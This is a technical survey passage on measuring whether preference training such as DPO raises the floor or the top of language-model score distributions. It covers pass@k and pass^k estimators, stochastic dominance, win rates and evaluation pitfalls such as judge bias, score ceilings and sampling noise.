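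*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this objective with reinforcement learning. In one task, a 70-million-parameter model completed film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive they were from 0 to 1. Training on the worst tenth of answers gave an average score of 0.66 over the worst fifth and 0.79 over the worst four-fifths. Training on the worst nine-tenths, which is close to ordinary training, gave averages of 0.29 and 0.89. Focusing training on the worst answers therefore appears to raise the floor but moderately lower scores in the rest of the distribution.

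But the figures for the second model can't all describe the same set of answers. Its worst 40% average 0.49 and its worst 60% average 0.69, so the answers between those two points would have to average 1.09 on a scale that ends at 1. This makes the size of the trade-off uncertain. On tests of harmfulness and toxicity, training on the worst tenth gave better averages over both the worst fifth and the worst four-fifths of answers, although the toxicity figures contain a similar inconsistency. These averages leave out the best fifth of answers, so they can't show a loss at the top.

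Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so users can adjust the level after training as they would a temperature. This model nearly matched models trained separately for each level. They compared it with prompting and with blends of separately trained models, but the baselines they list don't include the one a developer would most need, an ordinary model at a lower temperature.

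Standard DPO is poorly suited to reducing rare failures because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, 60,000 pairs of the model's own answers will contain only about 12 examples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward answers more often, so that training includes more of the rare failures.

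*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" to mean drift from the reference model rather than low scores. It adds a term to the DPO loss that penalises this drift token by token.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies risk measures to comparisons between answers. Its main version replaces an answer's average chance of beating an opponent's answer with a figure that gives more weight to the opponents it does worst against. They report better safety and no statistically significant drop in win rate. However, if all answers can be ranked on a single scale of quality, every answer does worst against the best opponents, so giving those opponents more weight could favour the top as much as the floor.

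### Asking every quantile to rise

One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if each of its quantiles is at least as high. If a trained model's scores dominated the old model's, its floor and top would be at least as high as before. In theory, ordinary DPO already achieves this, because its optimum shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards, so no quantile of the reward can fall. A dominance objective can therefore help only where real training departs from the optimum or the measured score differs from the reward.

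Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, apply dominance to log-ratios. One version of their method takes a batch of $n$ chosen and $n$ rejected answers, sorts the log-ratios $g$ within each group, and compares the two lists rank by rank:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(g_w^{(i)}-g_l^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $g_w^{(i)}$ and $g_l^{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest log-ratios among the chosen and rejected answers, and $h$ is a penalty that is large when the difference is negative. A batch can satisfy dominance even when the model fails on individual prompts. Suppose one pair has log-ratios of 1 for the chosen answer and 3 for the rejected one, and another has 5 and 0. The first pair is the wrong way round, and DPO would push the model to correct it. After sorting, the method compares 1 with 0 and 5 with 3, so it finds no violation.

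On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 31.3, compared with 27.4 for DPO and 17.1 before preference training. A version that compares the model's margins with those of the reference model scored 29.9. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with DPO. Melnyk and colleagues show larger margins at every percentile, but these are margins between the log-ratios of answers in the dataset, so this result doesn't show that the scores of newly sampled answers rose at every quantile.

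*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies dominance to the model's own samples. The method scores the samples for harm, sorts the scores into quantiles, and trains the model so that its distribution of harm is lower than a reference distribution. Developers can give more weight to some quantiles, such as those with the most harmful answers. This is closer to an objective that favours the floor, though it constrains harm and treats helpfulness as a separate reward.

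### Can one method raise both ends?

None of these experiments measures both the floor and the top on the same graded answers. Direct Diversity Optimization, a method designed for agents that act over many steps, comes closest to a gain at both ends. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) present it in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*. They take a successful run, return to a point in the middle, and have a much larger model try other actions from there. Each new branch ends in success or failure.

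Pairs of a successful and a failed branch use the ordinary DPO loss. For two successful branches $u$ and $v$, the loss instead has a finite target for the difference between their log-ratios:

$$g(u)-g(v)=-\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)}$$

If the reference model takes one successful branch four times as often as the other, the target reduces that ratio to two to one. Training therefore keeps both branches available while making failures less likely.

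Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of simple game-like tasks and a simulated web shop. They divided the number of different successful strategies by the number of attempts. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Temperature | Success | Successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.6 | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0 | 60% | 0.25 |
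| DPO | 0.6 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 0.6 | 76% | 0.40 |

Raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 lowers its success rate by only one point and lets it find almost as many strategies as the new method. But no temperature brings DPO's success rate near 76%. The new method also beats the SFT model on both success rate and number of strategies, so the gain in variety didn't lower the mean.

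Some of that gain comes from the higher success rate, since only successful strategies count. Dividing the last column by the success rate gives about 0.53 for Direct Diversity Optimization, 0.55 for SFT and 0.46 for DPO at the same temperature. On this rough measure, Direct Diversity Optimization preserved the SFT model's variety while making it succeed more often. The figures don't show how many tasks the agent solved on every attempt or at least once, so they are only indirect evidence about consistency and coverage.

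Ko and colleagues also tested reliability more directly. On one of the game benchmarks, they took runs in which an agent had succeeded, replaced one action, and let the same agent continue. The agent still succeeded 75.2% of the time when trained with Direct Diversity Optimization and 69.7% when trained with DPO.

All the methods in the main comparison trained on the same branches, so the larger model's help doesn't explain the lead over DPO, but it does add to the compute required. The larger model had 122 billion parameters, and replacing it with one of 35 billion cut success on that game benchmark from 92% to 87%. The method also needs an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state, which rules out most tasks with lasting effects in the real world.

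## Which statistics show whether the floor or the top has moved?

The right statistic depends on how people use a model's answers. Someone who always uses the first answer needs the mean score. A company whose agent handles thousands of similar requests needs to know how often every attempt succeeds. A programmer who generates twenty programs and uses tests to find one that works needs to know how often at least one does.

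| Use | Right-or-wrong answers | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, used as it comes | pass@1 | Mean score |
| Several attempts, all of which count | pass^k | Low quantile, or expected worst of k |
| Several attempts, with a reliable checker picking one | pass@k | Expected best of k |
| Finding out the most a model could do | pass@k with a large k | Expected best of a large k |

In the two middle rows, $k$ should match the number of attempts in real use. The row on checkers also depends heavily on the checker being reliable, because pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which answer was correct.

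The last row is for evaluators who ask whether a model can do something at all, such as break into a computer network. One success in a thousand attempts may worry them, but a test with no successes is hard to interpret. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will still fail every attempt in about 37% of 100-attempt tests. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, describes pass@k as an upper bound on performance, which is true only for the current model with k attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training.

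The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison between two training methods. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for either pass@1 or pass@8. On the MATH problems, the model trained for pass@1 did better with a single attempt (22.2% against 20.7%), but the model trained for pass@8 did better with sixteen attempts (48.4% against 42.6%).

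### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make $k$ attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them succeeds. *PythonSaga* (2024), a programming benchmark, traces this measure to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019 and notes that it gives noisy results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reduced the noise by making more attempts than $k$ and averaging over every possible group of $k$ attempts. Yao and colleagues applied the same idea to pass^k. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task are correct, the estimates for that task are

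$$\text{pass@k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}{\wedge}\text{k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible groups of $k$ attempts out of $n$. Of these groups, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ only successes. Suppose a model solves a task in six of ten attempts. Of the 210 possible groups of four, 209 include at least one success, so pass@4 is 99.5%. Only 15 groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 7.1%.

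Estimating pass@k as $1-(1-c/n)^k$ and pass^k as $(c/n)^k$ treats the observed success rate $c/n$ as the true one. On average, this underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines pass^k as $(c/n)^k$. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task and makes five attempts at each. The estimates average 11.0% for pass^5, whose true value is 3.1%, and 89.0% for pass@5, whose true value is 96.9%. Pass^k is overestimated because a lucky run of attempts raises $(c/n)^k$ by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

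The group-based formulas need at least $k$ attempts per task, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer. This matters when studies use different numbers of attempts. According to *PythonSaga*, the programming model StarCoder's developers drew 200 samples per problem from open models but only 20 from models accessed through an online interface. With 20 samples, pass@100 would have been an extrapolation.

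Evaluators should also calculate each statistic task by task and then average the results. Applying the formulas to the overall success rate can give a badly wrong answer when some tasks are harder than others.

### Equal averages with different floors and tops

Suppose an uneven model solves half of its tasks every time and the other half 20% of the time, while an even model solves each task 60% of the time.

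| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Even model | 60% | 13% | 97% |

Suppose an uneven model always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the others on 20% of attempts, while an even model solves every task on 60% of attempts. The chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, pass^4, is $(1^4+0.2^4)/2 \approx 0.50$ for the uneven model and $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$ for the even one. The chance that at least one succeeds, pass@4, is $(1+(1-0.8^4))/2 \approx 0.80$ for the uneven model and $1-0.4^4 \approx 0.97$ for the even one. The uneven model would suit a company that could identify the tasks it always solves and give it only those. Someone with a reliable checker and time for four attempts would be better served by the even model.

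If training turned the even model into the uneven one, pass^4 would almost quadruple and the mean would stay the same, even though the model's success rate on half the tasks would fall from 60% to 20%. A rise in average pass^k therefore doesn't show that the floor has risen on every task.

Which model looks better can also depend on the number of attempts. A broad model that solves each task on 10% of attempts has a pass@k of $1-0.9^k$, while a narrow model that solves half of the tasks on 50% of attempts and never solves the rest has a pass@k of $\tfrac12(1-0.5^k)$.

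| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad model | 10% | 34% | 47% | 52% | 88% |
| Narrow model | 25% | 47% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

The narrow model has higher coverage with up to six attempts and lower coverage from seven. If training had turned the broad model into the narrow one, a study with four attempts per task, like the main Sequent-Prover evaluation, would report a gain in coverage, while a study with twenty would report a large loss. The narrow model's pass^k is higher at every $k$, so a graph of consistency alone would not show that the model had lost the ability to solve half the tasks.

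### Splitting the variance

The first section split the total variance of scores into a part within prompts and a part between them. For right-or-wrong tasks, two of the statistics above are enough to calculate both parts. Write $P_1$ for pass@1 and $P_2$ for pass^2, each averaged over tasks. A task with success rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)=p-p^2$ between attempts, and the average of $p^2$ is $P_2$, so

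$$\text{variance within tasks}=P_1-P_2,\qquad \text{variance between tasks}=P_2-P_1^2$$

The uneven model has a $P_2$ of 0.52, so 0.08 of its variance is within tasks and 0.16 is between them. The even model has a $P_2$ of 0.36, so all of its variance, 0.24, is within tasks. A fall in the within-task part means that repeated attempts agree more often. It doesn't show whether they agree on success or failure, so readers also need the mean.

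Milletarì and Kundu warn against measuring the between-task part directly from the observed success rates, because those rates also vary randomly. If a model has a 50% chance of success on every task and makes five attempts at each, the observed rates have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, even though the tasks are equally hard. Estimating $P_2$ with the group-based formula removes nearly all of this error.

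### Measuring the reliability of agents

Much of the recent work on consistency concerns agents, which use tools such as databases and web browsers to carry out tasks over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many studies of agents report only pass@1, often from a single run, so readers can't tell whether an agent succeeds unreliably on many tasks or reliably on fewer.

Milletarì and Kundu ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters repeatedly on 507 business tasks, such as booking, insurance and banking support, before and after reinforcement learning. Average success rose from about 52% to 61%. The difference in coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, was no longer statistically significant with five attempts per task and almost vanished with twenty. Estimates of pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, were higher after training. Milletarì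 and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve.

The observed success rate rose on 291 individual tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of these rises and falls were individually significant, so many could be due to chance. Still, neither the mean nor an average pass^k would show that any tasks had got worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. To compare two versions of an agent, it applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes on each task. This test can detect a small but widespread improvement, such as many tasks going from one success to two. Pass^k misses such an improvement if the agent still fails some attempts.

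Other researchers measure consistency without regard to success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability. Their measure of outcome consistency averages this quantity over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate on a task:

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

Outcome consistency equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If training raises the success rate on a task from 0% to 20%, the mean, pass@k and pass^k all improve, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. It would therefore be a misleading measure of the floor, though it is reasonable for someone who wants predictable behaviour, because an agent that always fails at a task is easy to plan around.

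Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness (how well an agent copes with faults and rephrased instructions) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results). This score improved only slightly over that period, although accuracy rose substantially. It rose moderately on *τ-bench* but hardly at all on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks.

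They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula could also produce this result, because a small model gets a perfect consistency score on every task it always fails, while a larger model's score drops when it starts to solve some of those tasks occasionally. Pass^k for the same runs would help to separate the two explanations, because a task that a model always fails scores zero.

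A combined score can also hide a fall in one component when another rises. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging could conceal rare but catastrophic actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every measure separate, and evaluators set a minimum acceptable result for each before they run the tests.

### The best and worst of k graded answers

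Graded scores need a slightly different formula. Sort the $n$ scores for one prompt from lowest to highest, so that $x_1\le x_2\le\dots\le x_n$. The estimates of the expected best and worst of $k$ answers are

$$\text{best of }k=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}x_i,\qquad \text{worst of }k=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}\binom{n-i}{k-1}x_i$$

These also average over all groups of $k$ answers. The score $x_i$ is the highest in a group if the other $k-1$ members come from the $i-1$ scores below it, and there are $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ such groups. If every score is 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to pass@k and pass^k. Walder and Karkhanis prove that the estimate of the best score is unbiased. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) derives the same formula and obtains the estimate of the worst by reversing the signs of the scores.

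For the ten judge scores in the first section (2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8), the formulas give an expected best of four of 7.8 and an expected worst of 3.5. The table in that section gave 7.7 and 3.8 because it treated the ten scores as the model's whole distribution, so the same score could come up twice in a group. If the ten scores are only a sample, that calculation is biased and makes the best and worst look too close together. Random noise also matters, and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares biased and unbiased estimators by their mean squared error, which counts both noise and bias.

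Best-of-k is a useful statistic for *ProofOptimizer* because the proof checker is reliable. The researchers trained models to shorten mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Lean rejects any shortened proof that no longer works, so a user can safely keep the shortest one that passes. One model was trained with expert iteration (repeated fine-tuning on successful outputs) and the other with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reduction in proof length.

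| | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | 53.9% | 74.9% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.1% | 73.4% | 21.6% | 27.1% |

Reinforcement learning was better for a single attempt, and expert iteration was better for the best of 32. On miniF2F, however, the order at 32 attempts depends on whether the comparison uses average length or average percentage reduction. The shortest proofs averaged 152 tokens with reinforcement learning and 153 with expert iteration. Averaging lengths gives more weight to long proofs, while averaging percentage reductions counts every proof equally.

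Some evaluators turn graded scores into passes and failures. *Claw-Eval* counts a task towards pass@3 if the highest of three scores reaches 0.75 and towards pass^3 if the lowest does. Changing the threshold only modestly affected how models ranked by pass^3. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.89 for thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, and 0.74 for a threshold of 0.90.

The choice of threshold matters much more when the aim is to find out which end of the distribution moved, because a single threshold shows only how many answers crossed it. The first section compared a trimmed model, which mostly lost its worst answers, with a shifted model, which gained 0.9 on every answer. With a threshold of 6, only the trimmed model's pass rate rises. At 8.5, the trimmed model's pass rate stays at 0%, while the shifted model's rises from 0% to 30%. At 8, neither pass rate changes.

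### Comparing the whole distribution

A quantile-by-quantile comparison avoids the choice of threshold. Let $Q(q)$ be the score that a share $q$ of answers fall below. The difference at each point is

$$D(q)=Q_{\text{after}}(q)-Q_{\text{before}}(q)$$

If $D$ is the same everywhere, the whole distribution has shifted. If $D$ is positive at the low end and close to zero at the high end, the floor has risen and the top has barely moved. Medical researchers use similar plots to distinguish a shift in all children's body mass index from a change among only the heaviest children, as in *Risk factors for childhood obesity*.

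From the lowest of the ten scores to the highest, the trimmed model gains 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while the shifted model gains 0.9 at every rank. The mean rises by 0.9 in both cases. These gains compare scores at the same rank before and after training and don't track particular answers, since the answer that scored 2 before training has no counterpart afterwards.

A low quantile doesn't measure how bad the answers below it are. Two models could both have a 10th percentile of 5 while the worst tenth of answers averages 4.5 for one and 1 for the other. The mean of the worst 10%, a version of the CVaR from the previous section, shows this difference. It needs more samples, because each estimate uses only a tenth of the answers.

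*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to the whole distribution. One model has second-order stochastic dominance over another if the mean of its worst 1% of scores, its worst 2% and so on up to 100% is always at least as high as the other's. This is easier to satisfy than the first-order dominance of the previous section. First-order dominance makes a model the better choice for anyone who prefers higher scores, while second-order dominance guarantees this only for those who are also averse to risk.

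Both the trimmed and the shifted model have first-order dominance over the original. Neither has it over the other, because the trimmed model scores higher at the low end and the shifted model scores higher at the high end. But the trimmed model has second-order dominance over the shifted one. That ranking suits a cautious user who takes the first answer, but it is wrong for someone who draws many answers and keeps the best. That person could reverse the test by comparing the means of the best 1%, best 2% and so on, where the shifted model is always ahead.

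In real data, chance alone can make two quantile curves cross. Nitsure and colleagues therefore also measure how far one model $X$ falls short of first-order dominance over another model $Y$:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\int_0^1\max\big(Q_Y(q)-Q_X(q),\,0\big)^2\,dq}{\int_0^1\big(Q_X(q)-Q_Y(q)\big)^2\,dq}$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 0 means that $X$ dominates $Y$, and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means that $Y$ dominates $X$. With the trimmed model as $X$ and the shifted model as $Y$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.31, so the trimmed model is closer to dominating. Because the formula squares the gaps, the trimmed model's large lead among the worst two answers outweighs the shifted model's smaller lead among the best five.

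The standard deviation is a poor substitute for these measures. Suppose one model always scores 5, and another scores 5 nine times out of ten and 9 the rest of the time. The second model never scores lower than the first, yet its standard deviation is 1.2 and the first model's is 0. An evaluator who ranked models by mean minus standard deviation would give the first model 5 and the second 4.2, even though the second is better.

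All of these statistics can describe either repeated answers to one prompt or answers pooled over many prompts. For example, a model might score 9 every time on nine prompts and 3 every time on a tenth. The worst 10% of its pooled answers average 3, even though repeating a prompt never changes its score. The average of the worst answer to each prompt is 8.4, the same as the model's mean. The pooled figure describes the worst answers across all users, while the average of within-prompt figures describes the risk of getting a worse answer by chance.

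### What a win rate hides

Studies of DPO on open-ended tasks often report a win rate instead. If we draw one answer from the trimmed model and one from the original, and count a tie as half a win, the trimmed model wins 60% of the time. The shifted model also wins 60% of the time. Since the two models have the same mean and win rate, we can't tell from either number that training raised the floor in one case and the top in the other.

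A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so it can also hide a low mean. If the opponent always scores 8, a model that scores 9 on 60% of its answers and 0 on the rest wins 60% of comparisons but averages only 5.4.

The opponent's quality affects the win rate much like a pass threshold affects the pass rate. Against an opponent that always scores 4, the trimmed model wins every time, while the original and shifted models both win 80% of the time. Against one that always scores 8.5, only the shifted model wins. The win rate therefore tests the floor when the opponent is weak and the top when the opponent is strong.

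The choice of statistic can change how models rank. Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of quality into one score and used it to rank a group of language models. Flan-T5 came sixth by average win rate but close to last in the rankings based on stochastic dominance. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that win rate doesn't account for how badly a model does when it fails.

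### Is win rate the only evaluation that preferences can justify?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is nevertheless the only evaluation grounded in preference data. Such data contains prompts, pairs of answers and labels saying which answer someone preferred, but no scores. They set two conditions for an evaluation that relies on nothing else:

- If there is only one prompt and each model can give only one answer, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the new model's answer.
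- The evaluation must weight prompts, answers and opponents by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B the rest of the time, its result must be 30% of A's plus 70% of B's.

They prove that every evaluation meeting both conditions has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y_0}\Big[h\big(p(y\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the opponent's and $h$ is any increasing function. Setting $h(p)=p$ gives the ordinary win rate. If the Bradley–Terry model of preferences holds, setting $h$ to the log-odds gives the average reward, apart from a constant. The result therefore covers a wider family of measures than the term "win rate" suggests.

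The argument works well against measures that depend only on a fixed set of answer pairs. Ranking accuracy, for example, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher rating than the rejected one. It can be high even if the model would almost never produce either answer. The DPO loss has the same weakness, because it can fall while probability moves to bad answers outside the data. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by a measure other than the loss, such as win rate.

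The argument is a weaker case against measuring the floor and the top, because the second condition assumes that the user takes one answer. Suppose model A always scores 2, model B always scores 8, and a third model behaves like each of them half the time. The expected best of two answers is 2 for A, 8 for B and 6.5 for the mixture, but the condition would require the mixture to get 5, the average of A and B. Expected best-of-k, pass^k and quantiles all violate the condition because they describe what happens over several attempts. The proof therefore supports win rate for someone who takes a single answer and has only preference data, but it doesn't settle which statistic suits other uses.

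Even within the family, the proof gives no reason to prefer the ordinary win rate. For an answer with an even chance of beating the opponent's, the ordinary win rate treats a fall to 1% and a rise to 99% as equally important. If $h$ is the natural logarithm, the fall lowers the score by 3.9 and the rise increases it by only 0.7, so the evaluation puts much more weight on very bad answers. Preference data can't determine how much a bad answer should matter, so someone has to decide.

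Evaluators who have only a judge's preferences can still learn about both the floor and the top by comparing the models' worst and best answers. They can draw four answers from each model, have the judge pick the best of each four, and compare the two picks, then do the same with the worst. The table shows each trained model's win rate against the original, assuming independent draws from the ten scores and counting ties as half.

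| | Trimmed model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each | 60% | 60% |
| Best of four from each | 51% | 81% |
| Worst of four from each | 82% | 62% |

The best-of-four comparison shows that the trimmed model's top has hardly moved, and the worst-of-four comparison shows that its floor has risen. The shifted model gains 0.9 at both ends, but its win rate is higher at the top because the original model's best-of-four scores are bunched closely together. Win rates at different ends therefore don't measure gains on a common scale, so an evaluator needs graded scores to tell which end moved further.

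## What can make a floor-only gain appear where there is none, and what should a report state?

A model's scores can seem to improve only at the bottom of the distribution when every answer has improved equally, or when none has improved. Several ordinary features of an evaluation can create this false impression without anyone making an obvious mistake.

### A scale that stops too soon

Suppose five answers have true qualities of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and training improves each by 2. A judge whose scale stops at 10 records 4, 6, 8, 10 and 10 before training, and 6, 8, 10, 10 and 10 afterwards. The three worst answers gain 2 points each and the two best gain nothing, so a uniform improvement looks like the removal of bad answers.

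Scores in real evaluations can be close to this limit. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models grade two sets of answers to 29 questions, with a maximum score of 10. The sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so perfect answers would have scored only 0.7 or 0.6 points more.

Tests with right or wrong answers have the same problem. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten attempts at each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Cacioli had to set aside 52% of the questions because both versions' accuracy on them was exactly 0% or 100%. Evaluators can check for this before training by counting how many of the starting model's answers already get the top mark. If many do, the evaluators need harder prompts.

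### What the judge rewards

A judge that rarely gives top marks has a similar effect. Suppose a judge records the ten scores from the first section accurately up to 7, but adds only a third of a point for each point of quality above that. The shifted model, which improves every answer by 0.9, then seems to gain 0.9 on its five worst answers and 0.3 on its five best.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges avoided extreme ratings. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this gap comes from human error, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the graders overrated.

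Sunkavalli therefore turned to four sets of English essays that two people had graded independently, sorted the essays by the first person's marks and compared the models' marks with the second person's. The models still compressed the range of marks in two sets, but the effect disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. A judge may or may not have this fault, so an evaluator needs to test the judge on answers of known quality, including excellent ones.

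The judge also has to stay the same. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points. If the judge is updated after a developer grades the starting model but before they grade the DPO model, they could mistake the update for an effect of training.

Many judges favour long answers, and DPO often makes answers longer. Suppose all answers are equally good, but a judge gives 7 to long ones and 6 to short ones. If half the original answers are short and DPO makes every answer long, the mean rises from 6.5 to 7 and the worst score from 6 to 7, while the best stays at 7.

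*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) added a term to the DPO loss that accounts for annotators' preference for longer answers. This removed about half of the lengthening caused by ordinary DPO with no loss in judged quality, so much of the extra text had apparently added little. But correcting scores for length can have side effects. A model trained on preferences from GPT-4o scored low on AlpacaEval 2, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that the benchmark's length correction explains this, because the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. Reports should give answer lengths and scores both with and without length correction.

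The choice of automatic checker can determine whether a model's accuracy appears to rise or fall. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, scored a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K in two ways. The strict checker accepted only answers in the required format, while the flexible one also looked for the final number elsewhere in the text. After DPO, strict accuracy rose from 10.7% to 16.5%, but flexible accuracy fell from 62.9% to 42.9%.

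A limit on answer length can instead create a false loss. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the answers of a wordier model, and the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that reached the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. This made their most effective training method look like the most destructive one.

Scores can also rise while the text gets worse in ways the judge doesn't check for. Zhao and colleagues scored reconstructed texts by whether another model could answer questions from them. Over four rounds of DPO in one setting, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.61, while the share of highly repetitive texts rose from 0.6% to 28%.

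### Noise in the judge's scores

Yagubyan had each judge compare the same two answers 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict, and on one question 56% did. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and even the most reliable judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

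If a judge's errors are independent of the true scores, the variance of the recorded scores is the variance of the true scores plus that of the errors. Suppose the true scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so the recorded scores have one of 1.41. If an evaluator grades each of the old model's answers once but averages four grades for each of the new model's, the new model's recorded standard deviation drops to 1.12, even if the two models are identical. For normally distributed scores, this raises the expected worst of four answers by 0.3 and lowers the expected best by 0.3. If training has also improved every answer by 0.3, the expected worst recorded score rises by 0.6 and the expected best doesn't change.

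Noise can also hide a real change. If the true scores and the judge's noise each start with a standard deviation of 1, and training halves only the first, the recorded standard deviation falls only from 1.41 to 1.12. The evaluator can estimate the noise variance by grading some answers several times, then subtract it from the recorded variance.

Repeated grading can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance on a safety benchmark. In two applications, standard errors were 53–70% too small when they ignored choices such as the judge and the wording of its instructions. Adding more test items doesn't reduce the error from these choices. If one judge grades both models, its general harshness cancels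 out of the comparison, but a bias towards one model's style doesn't, which is a good reason to use several judges.

### Too few answers to see the tails

A study may detect a change at the floor but miss one at the top because bad answers are more common than excellent ones. Suppose researchers draw 16 answers to each of 30 prompts before and after training, and training halves the share of bad answers from 20% to 10% and doubles the share of excellent ones from 1% to 2%. Among 480 answers, the expected number of bad ones falls from 96 to 48, while that of excellent ones rises from about 5 to about 10.

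Even if all 480 answers count as independent, the change at the floor is more than four standard errors and the change at the top is only 1.3. The study would probably report a higher floor and no significant change at the top, even though excellent answers had become twice as common.

Unequal sample sizes cause a different error. The lowest of 16 normally distributed scores averages 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of four averages 1.03 below. An evaluator who compared the lowest of 16 old answers with the lowest of four new ones would see an average rise of 0.74 standard deviations even if the model had not been trained. The formulas in the previous section avoid this by using the same $k$ for both models.

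### Different sampling temperatures

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and illustrates why with a hypothetical true-or-false test. At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to one across the questions. At temperature zero, it gives its more likely answer every time, so it is always right on three-quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest. With no training, the lower temperature raises accuracy from 67% to 75%. On the same assumptions, it also raises pass^4 from 30% to 75% and lowers pass@4 from 96% to 75%.

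Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from variation between repeated answers. At 0.2, most of it came from differences between questions, although the total noise was about the same.

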